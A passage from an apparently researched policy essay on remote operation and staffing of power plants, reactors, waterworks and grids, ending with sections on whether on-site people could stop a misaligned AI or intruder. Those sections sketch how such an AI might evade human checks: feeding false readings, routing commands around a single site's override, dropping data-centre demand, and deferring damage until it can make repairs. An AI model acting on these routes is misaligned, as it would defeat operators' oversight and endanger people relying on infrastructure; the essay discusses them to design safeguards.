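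METI amended the rule in March 2021. Under the draft set out in METI's *火力発電所における遠隔常時監視制御の導入に向けた対応について* (2021), technicians must still be on duty in a control room at all times, but that room can be away from the plant. The owner must be able to control or stop the plant safely if something goes wrong at the plant or in the control room.

Moving the operator to a remote control room doesn't eliminate the job, so a company saves staff only if it runs several plants from the same room. METI warned of lost communications, cyberattacks and misunderstandings between staff in the control room and at the plant. Its proposal still included people to patrol the plant and respond to disasters.

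### The chief electrical engineer

Anyone in Japan who owns a power station, a substation or a building supplied at more than 600 volts must normally appoint a chief electrical engineer to supervise its safety. People who work on the equipment must follow that engineer's safety instructions. METI's *電気保安人材を巡る対応状況について* (2026) summarises recent changes to the system and labels them all as responses to labour shortages.

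The first exception, made in 1965, had more to do with cost. The government let owners of small installations hire an outside organisation instead of appointing an engineer, because it feared that owners who couldn't afford an engineer would not appoint one. Since 2013, one engineer has also been able to supervise several larger sites through a team of technicians.

| Requirement | Earlier rule | Current rule |
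|---|---|---|
| Reaching a site that an engineer supervises from elsewhere | Within two hours of the engineer's base | Since June 2022, within two hours of a trained technician's base |
| Sites per engineer with a team | Up to six as a guideline, with special caution above that | Same guideline, but since January 2026 METI has published what it expects for seven or more |
| Visits by an outside contractor | Usually monthly | Since April 2025, every three months if the owner meets certain conditions |

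The technician who goes to the site can be less qualified than the engineer giving the instructions. An electrician's licence or a diploma from an approved school can be enough. The owner must regularly teach the technician how to operate the breakers and whom to contact in an emergency. The owner must also protect the system against cyberattacks and plan for disasters.

If an engineer has seven or more sites, METI expects the company to limit the engineer's workload, maintain every site to the same standard and have enough people to handle faults at several sites at once. Solar-plant owners had asked for more than six sites per engineer because engineers were hard to find. In interviews for METI's *電気保安人材等に関する制度の合理化について* (2024), owners of high-voltage equipment also warned of dangers including too few field workers, an overworked engineer and confusion among outside helpers. An engineer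 supervising several large solar plants typically has about ten technicians and brings in another 10 to 30 people for annual inspections. The six-site limit therefore restricts how many sites one engineer supervises, while many more people do the physical work.

At Mission Substation in 2003, customers began to lose power 93 minutes after the first explosion, so a technician who took the full two hours would have arrived too late. For an offshore wind farm, somebody has to reach only the onshore breaker that disconnects it, not the turbines. METI evidently considers cutting off the electricity urgent and thinks repairs can wait.

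The owner can cut visits from once a month to once every three months only by installing sensors that detect overloaded equipment and current leaking from the wiring, and by replacing ageing equipment according to a plan. However, the sensors wouldn't detect a water leak or a damaged fence.

METI has refused to let owners outsource supervision of equipment connected at more than 7,000 volts. It argued in March 2024 that these plants' chief engineers were stationed on site, whereas a contractor would mostly come for inspections. Three months later, its *デジタル原則を踏まえた当課所管法令の適用に係る解釈の明確化等について* (2024) said that the law had never required a chief engineer to stay in a particular place. The two statements are compatible if the companies chose to station their engineers on site. But if the Digital Agency counted these provisions among its 1,020, its total includes some whose meaning didn't change.

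### A shortage of 50,000 and the accident figures

Japan may be short of about 50,000 electrical-safety workers by 2040 if it doesn't adopt measures such as AI and robots, according to METI's *電気保安分野を巡る環境変化を見据えた中長期的な安全確保に向けて* (2026). The workforce is now about 191,000. METI expects it to fall to 178,000 while the number needed rises to 227,000. New equipment and construction therefore account for about three-quarters of the gap, and the shrinking workforce accounts for the rest.

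The forecast is rough because it relies partly on a survey that 656 of about 1,600 companies answered, and it assumes that the workload will grow roughly in proportion to equipment and investment. Pay may also explain some of the recruiting difficulty. Electrical-safety workers in Japan earn about 10 percent more than the national average, compared with 39 percent more in the United States and 41 percent more in Germany.

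METI increased the chief-engineer examination to twice a year in 2022 and shortened the period of experience that contractors need. After these changes, the number of engineers in the main contractors' associations, which had been falling, began to rise in the year to March 2025. The shortage therefore seems to depend partly on how easily people can qualify, and remote supervision is only one way to reduce it.

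METI doesn't seem to have published a comparison of accidents before and after it relaxed the rules. In the year to March 2024, owners reported 214 electrical accidents at solar plants, 106 at thermal plants and 36 at wind farms. These figures can't be compared with earlier years to judge the reforms, because solar capacity grew about sixfold in a decade. METI also began counting smaller solar plants in 2021 and stopped counting some easily repaired faults in 2023.

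Figures on the causes of accidents are more useful. Of 80 wind-turbine breakdowns over three years, 24 resulted from wear or poor maintenance, which a visiting technician might catch. A fair test of the new rules would compare such faults at sites visited monthly with those at sites visited every three months, adjusting for the age of the equipment.

### The crew at an American reactor

US law is much stricter about nuclear power plants. Under 10 CFR 50.54(m), a plant with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on site on every shift. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examines and licenses each of them. While the reactor is running, a senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and another licensed person must be at the controls.

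The NRC adopted these minimum crew sizes in 1983, four years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators were on site during the accident, but misleading instrument readings led them to believe the reactor had too much water, and they cut back the emergency cooling. The NRC responded by requiring larger and better-trained crews.

Staffing four posts around the clock takes about 20 employees. At the median pay for power operators used earlier, they would cost about $2.1 million a year before benefits, though reactor operators usually earn more. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time would spread that cost over 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, or about 27 cents per megawatt-hour. A five-megawatt microreactor running as often would produce only 39,420 megawatt-hours, so the same crew would cost about $53 per megawatt-hour. This difference is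 the main economic argument for changing the rule.

Developers can already ask for an exemption. In 2021 the NRC accepted a plan by NuScale, which designs small reactors, for three licensed operators to run up to 12 reactors from one control room. The operators would still be at the plant. This arrangement works for a company with 12 reactors in one place, but a mine or a remote town may need only one reactor.

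### What Part 53 allows

The NRC announced new licensing rules, 10 CFR Part 53, on 25 March 2026, saying they would make licensing faster and cheaper while keeping safety a priority (NRC (2026)). The rules took effect on 29 April, according to the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). Developers can still apply under the older Parts 50 and 52 instead.

Part 53 lets a developer propose the number of licensed operators based on an analysis of the plant, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). It gives more flexibility to what it calls a self-reliant-mitigation facility. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* explains that the owner must show that the plant meets the safety criteria without relying on any human action to limit an accident. The plant can then use "generally licensed" operators,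 whom the rule licenses as a group, so the NRC doesn't have to license each one.

A general licence changes who checks an operator's competence. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, a summary of the rule, describes Part 53 as also contemplating remote operation and smaller crews. The draft that the NRC published in October 2024 kept a human operator. A generally licensed operator might be hundreds of miles away, but had to be able to see the plant's data, shut down the reactor from wherever they were, and send people to the site.

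Part 53 also allows load following, in which a plant changes its output automatically in response to outside signals. K&L Gates notes that the older rules don't permit this. Under those rules, an operator at the controls has to know about and consent to anything that could change the reactor's power. The 2024 draft of Part 53 required either an operator or an automatic system that could immediately refuse an unsafe demand.

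No commercial microreactor in the United States seems to be operated remotely, so there is no operating record for judging the new rules. Part 53 makes it easier to build a microreactor that never has a large local workforce. According to Perkins Coie, a factory can load the fuel and ship the finished reactor if the reactor has features that prevent a chain reaction in transit.

### Passive safety against local judgment

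A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so shutdown alone doesn't make the reactor safe. A day later, the fuel still gives off roughly 0.5 percent of the reactor's full heat output. For a large reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is 15 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if cooling fails. A microreactor that normally produces 15 megawatts of heat would give off only about 75 kilowatts, which might escape through the vessel walls into the surrounding air or ground.

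Developers call this passive safety, because it doesn't need pumps, electricity or people. Many designs also use fuel in which the chain reaction slows as the temperature rises. If a reactor really behaves this way, an operator on site has little to do in an accident and could make it worse, as happened at Three Mile Island. People near a small reactor are also at risk. In 1961 three servicemen died at SL-1, an experimental army reactor in Idaho, when one of them pulled a control rod too far out by hand.

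Critics doubt that an analysis can establish this before anyone has run the reactor. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, has long argued that the NRC should not relax its requirements for new designs based on untested safety claims. In January 2022 the NRC denied Oklo's application to build a small reactor in Idaho because the company hadn't provided enough information about possible accidents and the systems that would prevent them.

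Fukushima is the best-known argument for keeping people on site. When an earthquake struck in March 2011, the plant's running reactors shut down automatically, but the tsunami cut the power to their cooling systems. Workers connected car batteries to read the instruments and went into dark, radioactive buildings to open valves by hand. Three reactors melted down anyway. Staff in a distant control room could not have done this work. The accident is weaker evidence that microreactors need staff on site, since they would have far less heat to remove and may not need powered cooling.

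American nuclear plants commonly protect their most important systems from intruders with devices that let data out but no commands in. These devices allow remote monitoring, but controlling the reactor remotely requires sending commands in. A developer could reduce the danger by allowing only one remote command, to shut down. An intruder could then cut off power, which might be serious for a hospital or military base, but could not raise the reactor's output. Allowing remote load following, in which operators adjust output to match demand, would give up some of that protection.

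The savings from remote operation depend on how many reactors share a control room. One 24-hour post for a single five-megawatt reactor would add about $13 per megawatt-hour, compared with $1.33 if ten reactors shared it. The older security rule also requires at least ten armed responders at a power reactor, which takes about 50 employees. Part 53's graded security requirements could affect a microreactor's costs more than its operators do.

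### What the law accepts instead of presence

| Rule | Human role that remains | Main substitute for presence |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, large thermal plants | Technicians watch constantly from a control room | Remote control and a reliable way to stop the plant |
| Japan, several sites under one engineer | Engineer supervises from elsewhere | A technician within two hours |
| Japan, contractors' three-monthly visits | Contractor inspects four times a year | Sensors and planned replacement |
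| US reactors, Parts 50 and 52 | Licensed crew on site | None without an exemption |
| US reactors, Part 53, self-reliant | Generally licensed operator, possibly remote | A design that needs no human action in an accident |

Japan's two-hour rule is still based on the assumption that somebody may have to operate the equipment by hand. A regulator could test compliance cheaply by calling out a technician at night and timing the journey, but METI's published conditions mention training, not a timed drill. The American pipeline rule on manual operation has a similar gap, since a company might pass its yearly test by telephone.

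Part 53 relies on the design, which is harder to test. How long someone takes to arrive doesn't matter if the analysis is right, but if it is wrong, the owner may have nobody nearby who can help, and every reactor of the same design may have the same fault. California is more cautious with plants that purify wastewater for drinking, and lets an owner apply to reduce on-site staffing only after 12 months of operation. The NRC could similarly keep a crew at the first reactor of each design for a year and record every time they had to step in.

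## Whether people on site could stop an automated system

Most of the automation in the earlier cases, such as protection relays and float switches, follows fixed rules. Some utilities now also use artificial intelligence (AI) that learns from past data how far to open a valve or how much chemical to add. If the AI controls the equipment directly, its commands take effect unless a person steps in, but if it only makes recommendations, nothing happens until an operator acts on them.

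### Direct control at South Korean waterworks

K-water, South Korea's state water company, runs AI that controls equipment at 44 purification plants (이, 2026, *마키나락스, 수돗물 생산 현장에 생성형 AI 심는다*). *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) explains how the AI sets the dose of coagulant. Sensors measure the incoming water's temperature, acidity, cloudiness and conductivity. The software sorts the water into one of ten types, such as water after heavy rain or water full of algae, and predicts the right dose. It then sets the dosing rate and corrects it as new measurements arrive.

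Similar models open the inlet valves, add chlorine and schedule the filters. The software recalculates every one to five minutes. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* reports that the AI also switches pumps on and off. Previously, an operator tested a sample in the laboratory, compared it with past results and set the dose by hand. Shin writes that this took more than 30 minutes when the water changed suddenly.

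Operators still work on site, at least at Hwaseong, where K-water first tried the system. A1-HRD (2025), a network of Asian water utilities, visited in October 2024 and recorded 25 employees, who worked two shifts in teams of four. Filling four posts day and night takes about 20 employees, so the plant probably always has a team on duty, though the team has very little involvement in chemical dosing.

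The team couldn't realistically approve each setting. If all eight treatment processes recalculate every one to five minutes, the plant produces between 2,304 and 11,520 settings a day. At one minute each, checking them would take 38 to 192 hours of work, and four people on duty around the clock supply 96. The software therefore has to act without prior approval, though the team can watch for bad results.

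이 reported that operators also couldn't easily see why the AI had chosen a setting. In June 2026 the AI company MakinaRocks announced that K-water had hired it to test a language model that would help explain the choices, on a closed network with no internet connection. Such explanations are useful only if they match what the dosing software did. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published with eight partners from seven countries, leaves open whether explanation tools are good enough for industrial control.

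K-water may eventually need fewer people on site. Shin puts the savings from AI at $6.79 million a year, including $3.15 million from replacing staff inspections with continuous monitoring. According to Park's *K-water AI-first Strategy* (2025), the company's strategy to 2030 includes gradually expanding unmanned operation. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant* reports a 78 percent gain in labour efficiency at the plant, which could mean fewer workers or more output from the same workers.

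Other plants are adopting direct control. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"* describes a South Korean company whose AI used to suggest settings to operators and would now apply them itself. *수자원공사, 베트남에 제2호 AI 정수장 기술 수출…하노이 송둥정수장 도입* (주, 2026) reports that K-water sold its system to a second Vietnamese waterworks in October 2026. A draft international standard based on K-water's technology has passed its main vote, and K-water expects the final version in 2027.

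### Advice in grid control rooms

Grid operators have mostly limited AI to giving advice. The California Independent System Operator (California ISO), which coordinates maintenance across much of the western United States, receives more than 700 new requests a day to take generators or power lines out of service. Each night, its AI checks over 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes and flags problems for the staff, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Reviewers make the final decision. Khuhro, an executive at OATI, which built the software, describes it as in daily use. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, an earlier account by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan of the California ISO, called it a pilot.

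Similar tools include GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory, which runs grid studies and recommends actions to the operator. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents an AI tool that helps operators make sense of SCADA alarms.

| Software | What it does | What a person must do before anything happens |
|---|---|---|
| Protection relay | Trips a breaker under a fixed rule | Nothing |
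| K-water's AI | Sets valves, pumps and chemical doses | Nothing |
| California ISO's AI | Flags problems in maintenance requests | Approve or refuse the request |
| GridMind | Recommends actions and explains them | Decide and send the command |

Advice can become control in practice if people stop checking it. Khuhro says reviews take about 40 hours of staff time a day, or roughly three and a half minutes per new request. If reviewers later look only at the requests the software flags, the software will in effect have approved all the others. The panel Khuhro describes was asked how to catch events that a model misses, and answered partly that people remain a second line of defence. A company could test that defence by slipping in a few requests with known faults and counting how many the reviewers catch.

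In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners advise companies to limit AI's direct control of equipment when no person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also advise against using language models for safety decisions and want every AI-run process to be able to fall back on ordinary automation or manual operation.

### The argument for people as a check

Some writers on AI risk see the need for human cooperation as a safeguard against misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users didn't intend. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments have served people partly because they depended on people's work, and that replacing that work with AI would weaken people's influence. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that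 anyone seizing a country has needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help, and that AI could take their place.

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano worries that a shock could cause one automated system after another to fail when society depends on them too heavily to recover.

These arguments concern whole societies. Applied to infrastructure, they imply that an AI trying to black out a city would need somebody to open the breakers, and that an operator at the substation could refuse. K-water's dosing models are unlikely to pose this threat, since they only predict settings for one plant. The worry is more capable AI agents that can plan and could send commands through SCADA, either because a company gave them access or because they broke in.

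An operator on site could stop such an agent only if its command passed through the site. If the command arrived as a telephone order, the operator would have to refuse it even though it looked legitimate. If it went straight to the equipment, the operator would have to notice it in time and be able to override it.

### Whether the command passes through a person

With remote operation, a command to open a breaker goes to the remote terminal unit (RTU) at the site and doesn't have to go through a person, even if somebody is in the building. At Hwaseong, software moves the valves while four people are on duty.

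To make switching depend on a person at the site, a company would have to leave the selector switch at "local" and telephone its orders to the operator, and it would lose fast remote switching. As a compromise, it could require a person at the site only for the few commands that could cut off a very large number of customers.

Someone could also destabilise the grid without sending a command to any utility site. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued its highest-level alert about data centres and other large computing sites. In some events, more than 1,000 megawatts of their demand had disappeared within seconds (Cuthrell, 2026, *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*). That is comparable to losing a large power station, but it leaves the grid with too much electricity instead of too little.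 The customers had cut their own demand, so a substation operator would have had no order to refuse.

An AI that controlled enough computing could presumably cause a similar drop in electricity demand by pausing its work. NERC has also published guidance on customers with such large loads, but Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes that guidance as voluntary.

### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

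The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, which cut power to more than 50 million people, shows how little time people may have to notice a problem. Investigators attributed it to a combination of technical weaknesses and did not cite AI as a cause.

The grid's voltage had risen too high. Engineers control voltage partly through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the network without delivering useful energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to the electricity they produced, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Protection relays then disconnected some plants because of the high voltage. Those plants stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further.

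ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* give the sequence.

| Time on 28 April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 p.m. | Power swings back and forth across the grid twice, and operators calm it |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins its final rise |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts |
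| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts begin to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

An operator standing beside the Granada transformer would have had 19 seconds before the next big loss, hardly enough time to telephone the control room even if they had understood the danger at once.

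The operators had equipment that could have helped. Shunt reactors are large coils that absorb reactive power, and at 12:32 about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of the other reactors minutes earlier, when the voltage was low. Connecting the rest required manual switching, which here seems to mean a decision by a control-room operator rather than a trip to the reactor, and there wasn't time for it. The expert panel recommended switching reactors automatically, so that no operator would need to act.

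Automatic systems didn't save the grid either. They disconnected customers as designed, but their designers had planned for a shortage of generation rather than high voltage.

People could have made more difference before that day. Wrong protection settings caused some power plants to disconnect at voltages they should have tolerated. A technician checking those settings would have had months to find the mistake. The panel also wants companies to investigate every unexpected disconnection, even when no customer notices.

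Some harmful commands work more slowly. At Lowermoor, customers began to complain roughly three hours after the driver filled the wrong tank, and at Bremanger the valve stayed open for four hours. Someone on site who tested the water or looked at the river could have acted in time.

But that person would need a measurement that the AI couldn't alter. A misaligned AI or an intruder might send false readings to the screen. Taum Sauk's operators trusted a wrong water level even without anyone trying to deceive them. Hwaseong's old laboratory tests gave operators a separate check several times a day or more. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. A company that uses AI to set doses could keep a daily hand test, even if the software normally does better.

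### What a local override can reach

An operator who does notice may be able to block further commands with the selector switch. The switch's main limit is that it protects only one site. If an operator blocks remote commands at a city substation, an intruder can still cut off its customers by opening breakers at the substation that feeds it. At North Hyde the undamaged standby transformer lost its supply in a similar way. To protect a city, a company would need somebody at every site along at least one supply route.

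An AI agent might exploit this better than a program with a fixed list of commands, since it could look for another route when one closed.

After stopping an automated system, the operator also has to know how to run the equipment. CISA warns that people who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Colonial Pipeline's chief executive described a similar loss with ordinary SCADA, as older workers retired. If AI handles both routine and unusual situations, operators will get even less practice.

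Overrides can also be mistaken, as they were at Three Mile Island. Suppose one command in a million is harmful, and an operator wrongly blocks one safe command in a thousand. The operator would block about 1,000 safe commands for every harmful one received. A wrong block usually leads only to a telephone call, so letting operators block commands may still be worthwhile at an important site. During an emergency, however, the delay could do as much damage as the attack.

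### Refusing an order that looks legitimate

Operators have long been expected to question unsafe orders, such as an instruction to energise a line while a crew is working on it. They have had much less freedom to question whether an order makes sense for the network. NERC's standard TOP-001 requires companies to follow a transmission operator's instruction unless that is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements, so suspicion alone is not grounds for refusal. AESO's *TOP 001 AB 6*, the version that Alberta's grid operator will apply from January 2028, requires transmission operators to keep their areas reliable by acting themselves or issuing instructions.

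Another NERC standard requires the person receiving a spoken instruction to repeat it back. This catches a misheard breaker number but can't expose an impostor. The same weakness would also apply to "Fred", the operator whom American security experts recalled with nostalgia after the first Ukrainian attack, because he changed settings when told to.

Local staff have good reason for this obedience. In February 2021, during a severe cold spell, the Texas grid operator ordered utilities to cut off customers because too many power stations had failed. The grid was less than five minutes from the point at which more generators could have disconnected automatically. If local staff had stopped to argue, they might have caused a statewide blackout. Staff inside one substation can't easily tell whether an order to black out a district comes from a dispatcher saving the grid or an intruder attacking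 it.

Experiments in hospitals suggest how people respond to a doubtful order given by telephone. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had a caller posing as an unknown doctor order nurses to give twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Of 22 nurses, 21 were ready to give it when an observer stopped them. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test with a drug the nurses knew and let them talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 were ready to obey.

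Both samples were small, and working conditions at a substation differ from those on a hospital ward. But the difference between the results suggests that people refuse more often when they know the subject and have somebody to ask. An operator alone at a substation at night might know the equipment well but have nobody to consult except the control room that gave the order. At Marshall, the controller deferred to his shift leads.

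AI also makes false orders more convincing. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the colleagues were AI-generated fakes. Copying a dispatcher's voice would be easier than faking a whole video meeting.

A fixed procedure would be more reliable than an operator's instinct. The operator could call back on a separate line, or have a second person in another building confirm any order that would cut off more than a set number of customers. Utilities could test the procedure with unannounced false orders, as many companies test their staff with fake phishing emails. A callback could take too long in a real load-shedding emergency, so utilities would need to exempt those emergencies or prepare codes for them in advance.

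### Repair crews and inspection robots

Even if nobody on site could stop an AI, it would still depend on people for repairs. An AI that wrecked the grid would eventually cut the electricity to its own computers. This gives a misaligned AI with long-term goals a reason not to cause lasting damage, at least until it has another way to make repairs. That reason wouldn't apply to a human attacker who uses AI and doesn't care what happens to the AI afterwards.

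The Iberian blackout shows how much restoration can depend on people. Portugal restored its transmission grid at 12:22 a.m. and Spain at about 4 a.m., nearly 16 hours after the collapse. Power Magazine reports that attempts to restart several Spanish regions independently failed, so operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Telephone failures at local network companies and power plants slowed the work. The expert panel recommended at least 24 hours of backup communications and a realistic restart test every three years.

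*El 28A evidencia un sistema sostenido por el sobreesfuerzo de sus plantillas*, a statement by the Spanish trade union CCOO, credits the recovery largely to skilled technical teams and calls for more staff. The union has an interest in that conclusion, and the statement includes no figures for how many people worked at substations that day. The union still seems right that a more complex grid needs more skilled repair work.

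Repair crews could therefore refuse to help an AI that had openly turned against people, but they would be less likely to refuse if nobody had noticed. Crews normally receive a work order from a computer system, drive to the site and replace what it lists. If an AI wrote the order, the crew might have no reason to doubt it. Even if they did refuse, that would take days or weeks to have an effect, while a blackout can do its damage in hours.

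Robots may take over some site visits. World Nuclear News' *KHNP deploys four-legged robot in Kori decommissioning* describes an autonomous robot that measures radiation at a South Korean reactor. K-water plans to use robots to inspect dangerous areas, and India's POWERGRID has patented a robot for substations. These machines inspect equipment but don't replace a burnt coil or a cracked bushing, so AI still depends on people for most repairs.

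Robots would still weaken one of the human checks. A worker on a round brings back observations that haven't passed through the company's computers, whereas a robot's pictures and readings travel over a network that an intruder might control. A company that switches to robots could keep some unscheduled visits by people and choose them without using the same software.

### A few guarded control rooms or thousands of sites

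Someone worried about AI might prefer to put people in the control rooms rather than at the substations. There are far fewer control rooms, operators there can see the whole network, and a company can afford to guard the rooms well. Keeping one operator at each of POWERGRID's 192 substations in 2015 would have taken about 960 employees. Adding one more person around the clock to each of its ten control rooms would take about 50. That person could have a single job, such as approving any command that would cut power to a large area.

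A regulator would also find ten control rooms much easier to inspect than 192 substations. Control-room staff work beside colleagues, which may make them more willing to question a strange order than someone alone at a remote site. At Marshall, though, colleagues convinced each other of the wrong explanation.

The main argument against relying on control rooms is that compromising one gives access to every site it runs. A POWERGRID regional centre controls about 27 substations, and Enbridge's control room controls all of the company's oil pipelines. The intruders in Ukraine had to get into only three companies to open breakers at dozens of substations. If each substation had had an operator and no remote control, they would have had to deceive dozens of people.

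Intruders may also use AI to break in. CISA and its partners expect AI-enabled attacks on industrial control systems to increase as organisations deploy more AI. If AI makes attacks less work, intruders could try many companies at once, and a utility could no longer assume that it is too small to interest them.

This doesn't clearly favour spreading control out. If each of 192 sites had its own remote connection, a company would have 192 connections to defend, and the weak password at Bremanger shows that one poorly defended connection can let an attacker in. Splitting control among many sites protects a network only if they don't share the same passwords, software and suppliers. The Polish wind and solar farms were separate sites, but most used the same model of RTU.

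A company can also limit what any control room can do. A simple timer at each substation could restrict remote commands to opening one major breaker every few minutes. The timer would have no network connection, so somebody would have to visit the substation to change it. With this delay, an intruder would need much longer to black out a city, and crews would have a chance to reach some sites first. The timer would also slow a dispatcher who needed to cut off customers quickly to save the grid, so it would have to exempt the automatic load-shedding relays.
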